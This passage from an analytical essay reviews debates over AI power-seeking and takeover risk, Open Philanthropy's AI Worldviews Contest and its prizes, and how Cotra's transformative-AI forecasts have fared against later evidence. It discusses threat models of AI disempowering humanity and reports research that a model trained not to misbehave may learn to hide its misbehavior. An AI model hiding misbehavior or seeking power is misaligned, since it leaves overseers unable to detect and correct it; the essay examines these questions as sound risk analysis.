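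Carlsmith replied that developers want a system that is as harmless as a couch potato but far better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. He added that even a couch potato would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, and might seek other kinds of power if they became easy enough to get. But he conceded that some excellent scientists resemble couch potatoes, and that it was not hard to imagine making them better at science without making them much hungrier for power.

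They also disagreed about what an advanced system would look like. Garfinkel suggested that automated engineering might resemble the network of thousands of people and many programs behind the International Space Station. Danger could then come from how the parts interact, and studying individual models might do little to prevent it. Carlsmith was unsure how much this mattered. Garfinkel also had trouble picturing the "permanent disempowerment" of humanity, which made it hard for him to give it a probability.

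Carlsmith returned to the subject in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, arguing that the classic case relies heavily on AI systems being able to take over the world very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, a system has to weigh the trade-offs of trying, which complicates the argument. This develops the point about jumping jacks. He also concedes something to the skeptics, since anyone arguing for danger now has to show how easy a takeover would be.

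In Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance* (May 2023), Garfinkel still found it "completely plausible" that nobody could do anything about several of AI's risks. He said that someone in the Near East in 10,000 BC might have foreseen that farming would lead to autocratic empires but could hardly have stopped it, because farming states could take land from people who did not farm.

He now thought that losing control of AI systems was the risk most likely to differ from those earlier cases, and described how it might happen if systems like GPT-4 gained more autonomy. In 2018 he had struggled to apply the classic arguments about accidents to deep learning at all. GPT-4 had come out two months before the interview, so the technology may have influenced him more than any report did. The review and these remarks suggest that he thought the argument had improved but its central step was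 still weak. They don't address whether the foundation had justified its spending.

### The worldviews contest

The foundation also offered prizes to its critics. Schukraft (2022) announced the contest in November 2022 in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, writing that staff wanted to "continually test our arguments about AI". It was a successor to a contest that the FTX Future Fund had been running before FTX collapsed.

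Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) posed two questions in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*: how likely it was that someone would develop AGI by January 2043, and how likely an existential catastrophe from losing control of AGI would be if it arrived by 2070. The six prizes, of $25,000 to $50,000 each, totaled $225,000.

The judges were anonymous employees of the foundation. Their answers ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and about 5% to 50% on the second. Two-thirds of an essay's score depended on whether it changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on whether it clarified the concepts.

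Thorstad asked for a broader panel, saying that a foundation offering a scientific prize would normally fill only one or two of the judges' seats with its own people. Schukraft answered that staff had considered outside judges, but that the essays were meant to change the foundation's thinking, and an outsider could not easily represent its point of view. This is a good reason if the goal is to inform the foundation, but Thorstad wanted the contest to find good arguments whether or not the foundation already had the background to appreciate them. Schukraft acknowledged that the judges might miss an excellent point made in an unfamiliar style.

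Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named six winners from 135 entries.

| Prize | Authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Halperin, Mazlish and Chow | Financial markets do not expect AGI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Pope | Human evolution gives no evidence that AI will suddenly outrun efforts to keep it safe |
| $37,500 | Wheaton | AI systems are unlikely to pretend to share human goals by default |
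| $37,500 | Freitas-Groff | What comparable cases suggest about the risk of an AI takeover |
| $25,000 | Cohen | AI trained to imitate people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Bates | How uncertainty about each premise affects the overall risk |

When a reader asked how far the contest had changed the foundation's views, Schukraft replied that the winning entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". He was not surprised that the winners were more skeptical of AI risk than the judges, since the contest had asked for the best challenges to their worldview. The contest brought many objections into the open, but the announcement did not identify which arguments the judges had found persuasive. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained that readers could not tell which points had helped the judges and which they had rejected.

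The prize money also went mainly to criticism from one direction. Among the winning essays, only the one on financial markets was mainly about timing, and it pointed to later dates. Hobbhahn's essay on Cotra's model argued for earlier dates and correctly questioned her assumption about algorithms, but it did not win a prize. One reader listed it among the pieces that deserved more attention.

A separate $75,000 went to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the foundation's AI worldview. The foundation had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the Institute's future research. This is the closest example in the record of funding following a challenge, and the money paid for more forecasting without changing how much went to AI.

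### The forecasts and what has happened since

Cotra forecast a change in the world economy, so her forecast is hard to score this early. Her threshold was a tenfold rise in the growth rate, to about 32% a year, and nothing like that has happened yet. Even so, her central date looks too late, because her inputs were wrong and capabilities have improved quickly.

| Forecast | Event | Central date |
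|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | 2050 |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI, with a lower bar | 2040 |
| Davidson's version of the model, 2023 | AGI | 2043 |
| The same model with Epoch AI's measurements, 2025 | AGI | 2030 |
| Cotra, in a later interview | AI better than the best experts at any remote work | Early 2030s |
| Kokotajlo, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* | Full automation of coding | 2029 |
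| Lifland, in the same document | Full automation of coding | Early 2030s |

Capabilities are easier to track. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long a person would need. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that by 2026 models could complete tasks of several hours and were close to a full day. Alexander concluded that a horizon of seconds, the low end of Cotra's range, had not been enough for transformative AI, and he doubted that a horizon of years would be necessary. He cited a guess that AI would begin seriously improving itself at a horizon of a few weeks to a few months, though the matching figure on METR's scale might be quite different. Keeping only the hypothesis of hours to days barely changes the model's result, so the much-criticized weights Cotra gave to the different horizons mattered far less than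 the rate of algorithmic progress she assumed.

Forecasts about 2050 could take decades to check, but shorter-term forecasts can test the same disagreement. Cotra told 80,000 Hours in a later interview that the Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel for this purpose, which grew out of her late 2023 request for proposals. The panel's 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and superforecasters answer detailed questions about the next six months, year and five years, such as whether companies will report slower hiring because of AI. Cotra wanted forecasters to explain how their answers fit their longer-run views, so that people could later check whose view was right.

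Participants in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* disagreed about how well the estimates had held up. One compared when Cotra and Yudkowsky expected AI that could kill everyone and run the economy alone. This participant guessed that Cotra's 2020 view implied about 2056, and inferred 2028 to 2030 from Yudkowsky's bet and a remark about children born in 2023. On these dates, the participant reckoned that Yudkowsky wins if such AI arrives before 2037, and thought that 55% likely. Another participant credited the foundation with changing its views considerably in two years, and thought Carlsmith's numbers had held up worse than Cotra's.

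Publishing Cotra's 2050 date helped people who changed the inputs behind it, like Kokotajlo, Davidson and Crox, whether or not the date was right. It may have misled people who simply adopted it.

### The cruxes that evidence has moved

Events have done the most to settle whether very capable systems are possible soon. In 2021, Garfinkel gave only a 30% chance that the systems in Carlsmith's first premise would be possible by 2070, and Wallace gave 10%. If recent progress justifies 90% and nothing else changes, Garfinkel's overall risk estimate rises from 0.4% to 1.2%, and Wallace's from about 2% to about 15%. Wallace might reject his new figure, since he linked building such systems to understanding their goals. But because the premises are written down, a reader can see why the same news should affect the two skeptics so differently.

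The dispute about economic growth has moved much less. In Cotra's later interview with 80,000 Hours, the host described predictions ranging from an extra 0.3 percentage points of growth a year to growth of more than 1,000% a year. Cotra thought each side could readily explain why the other was wrong. Those who expect slow change say people always overestimate new technology, while those who expect fast change say skeptics assume there must be a bottleneck without showing that it would hold growth near 2%. People on both sides have kept their views despite hearing each other's reasons and clear statements of the crux. Cotra hoped that measurements of how much AI speeds up real work might do more to bring them together.

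Whether advanced AI will seek power also remains in dispute. The same host noted that research had supported one of Cotra's earlier warnings, that a model trained not to misbehave may learn to hide its misbehavior. This supports one part of Carlsmith's argument, that developers could mistake a dangerous system for a safe one. It does not show that such systems would want to disempower humanity, and Thorstad still disputed that step in June 2026. In 2025, the former Berkeley researcher still considered a 10% chance of ruin reasonable because so little evidence on the question had arrived.
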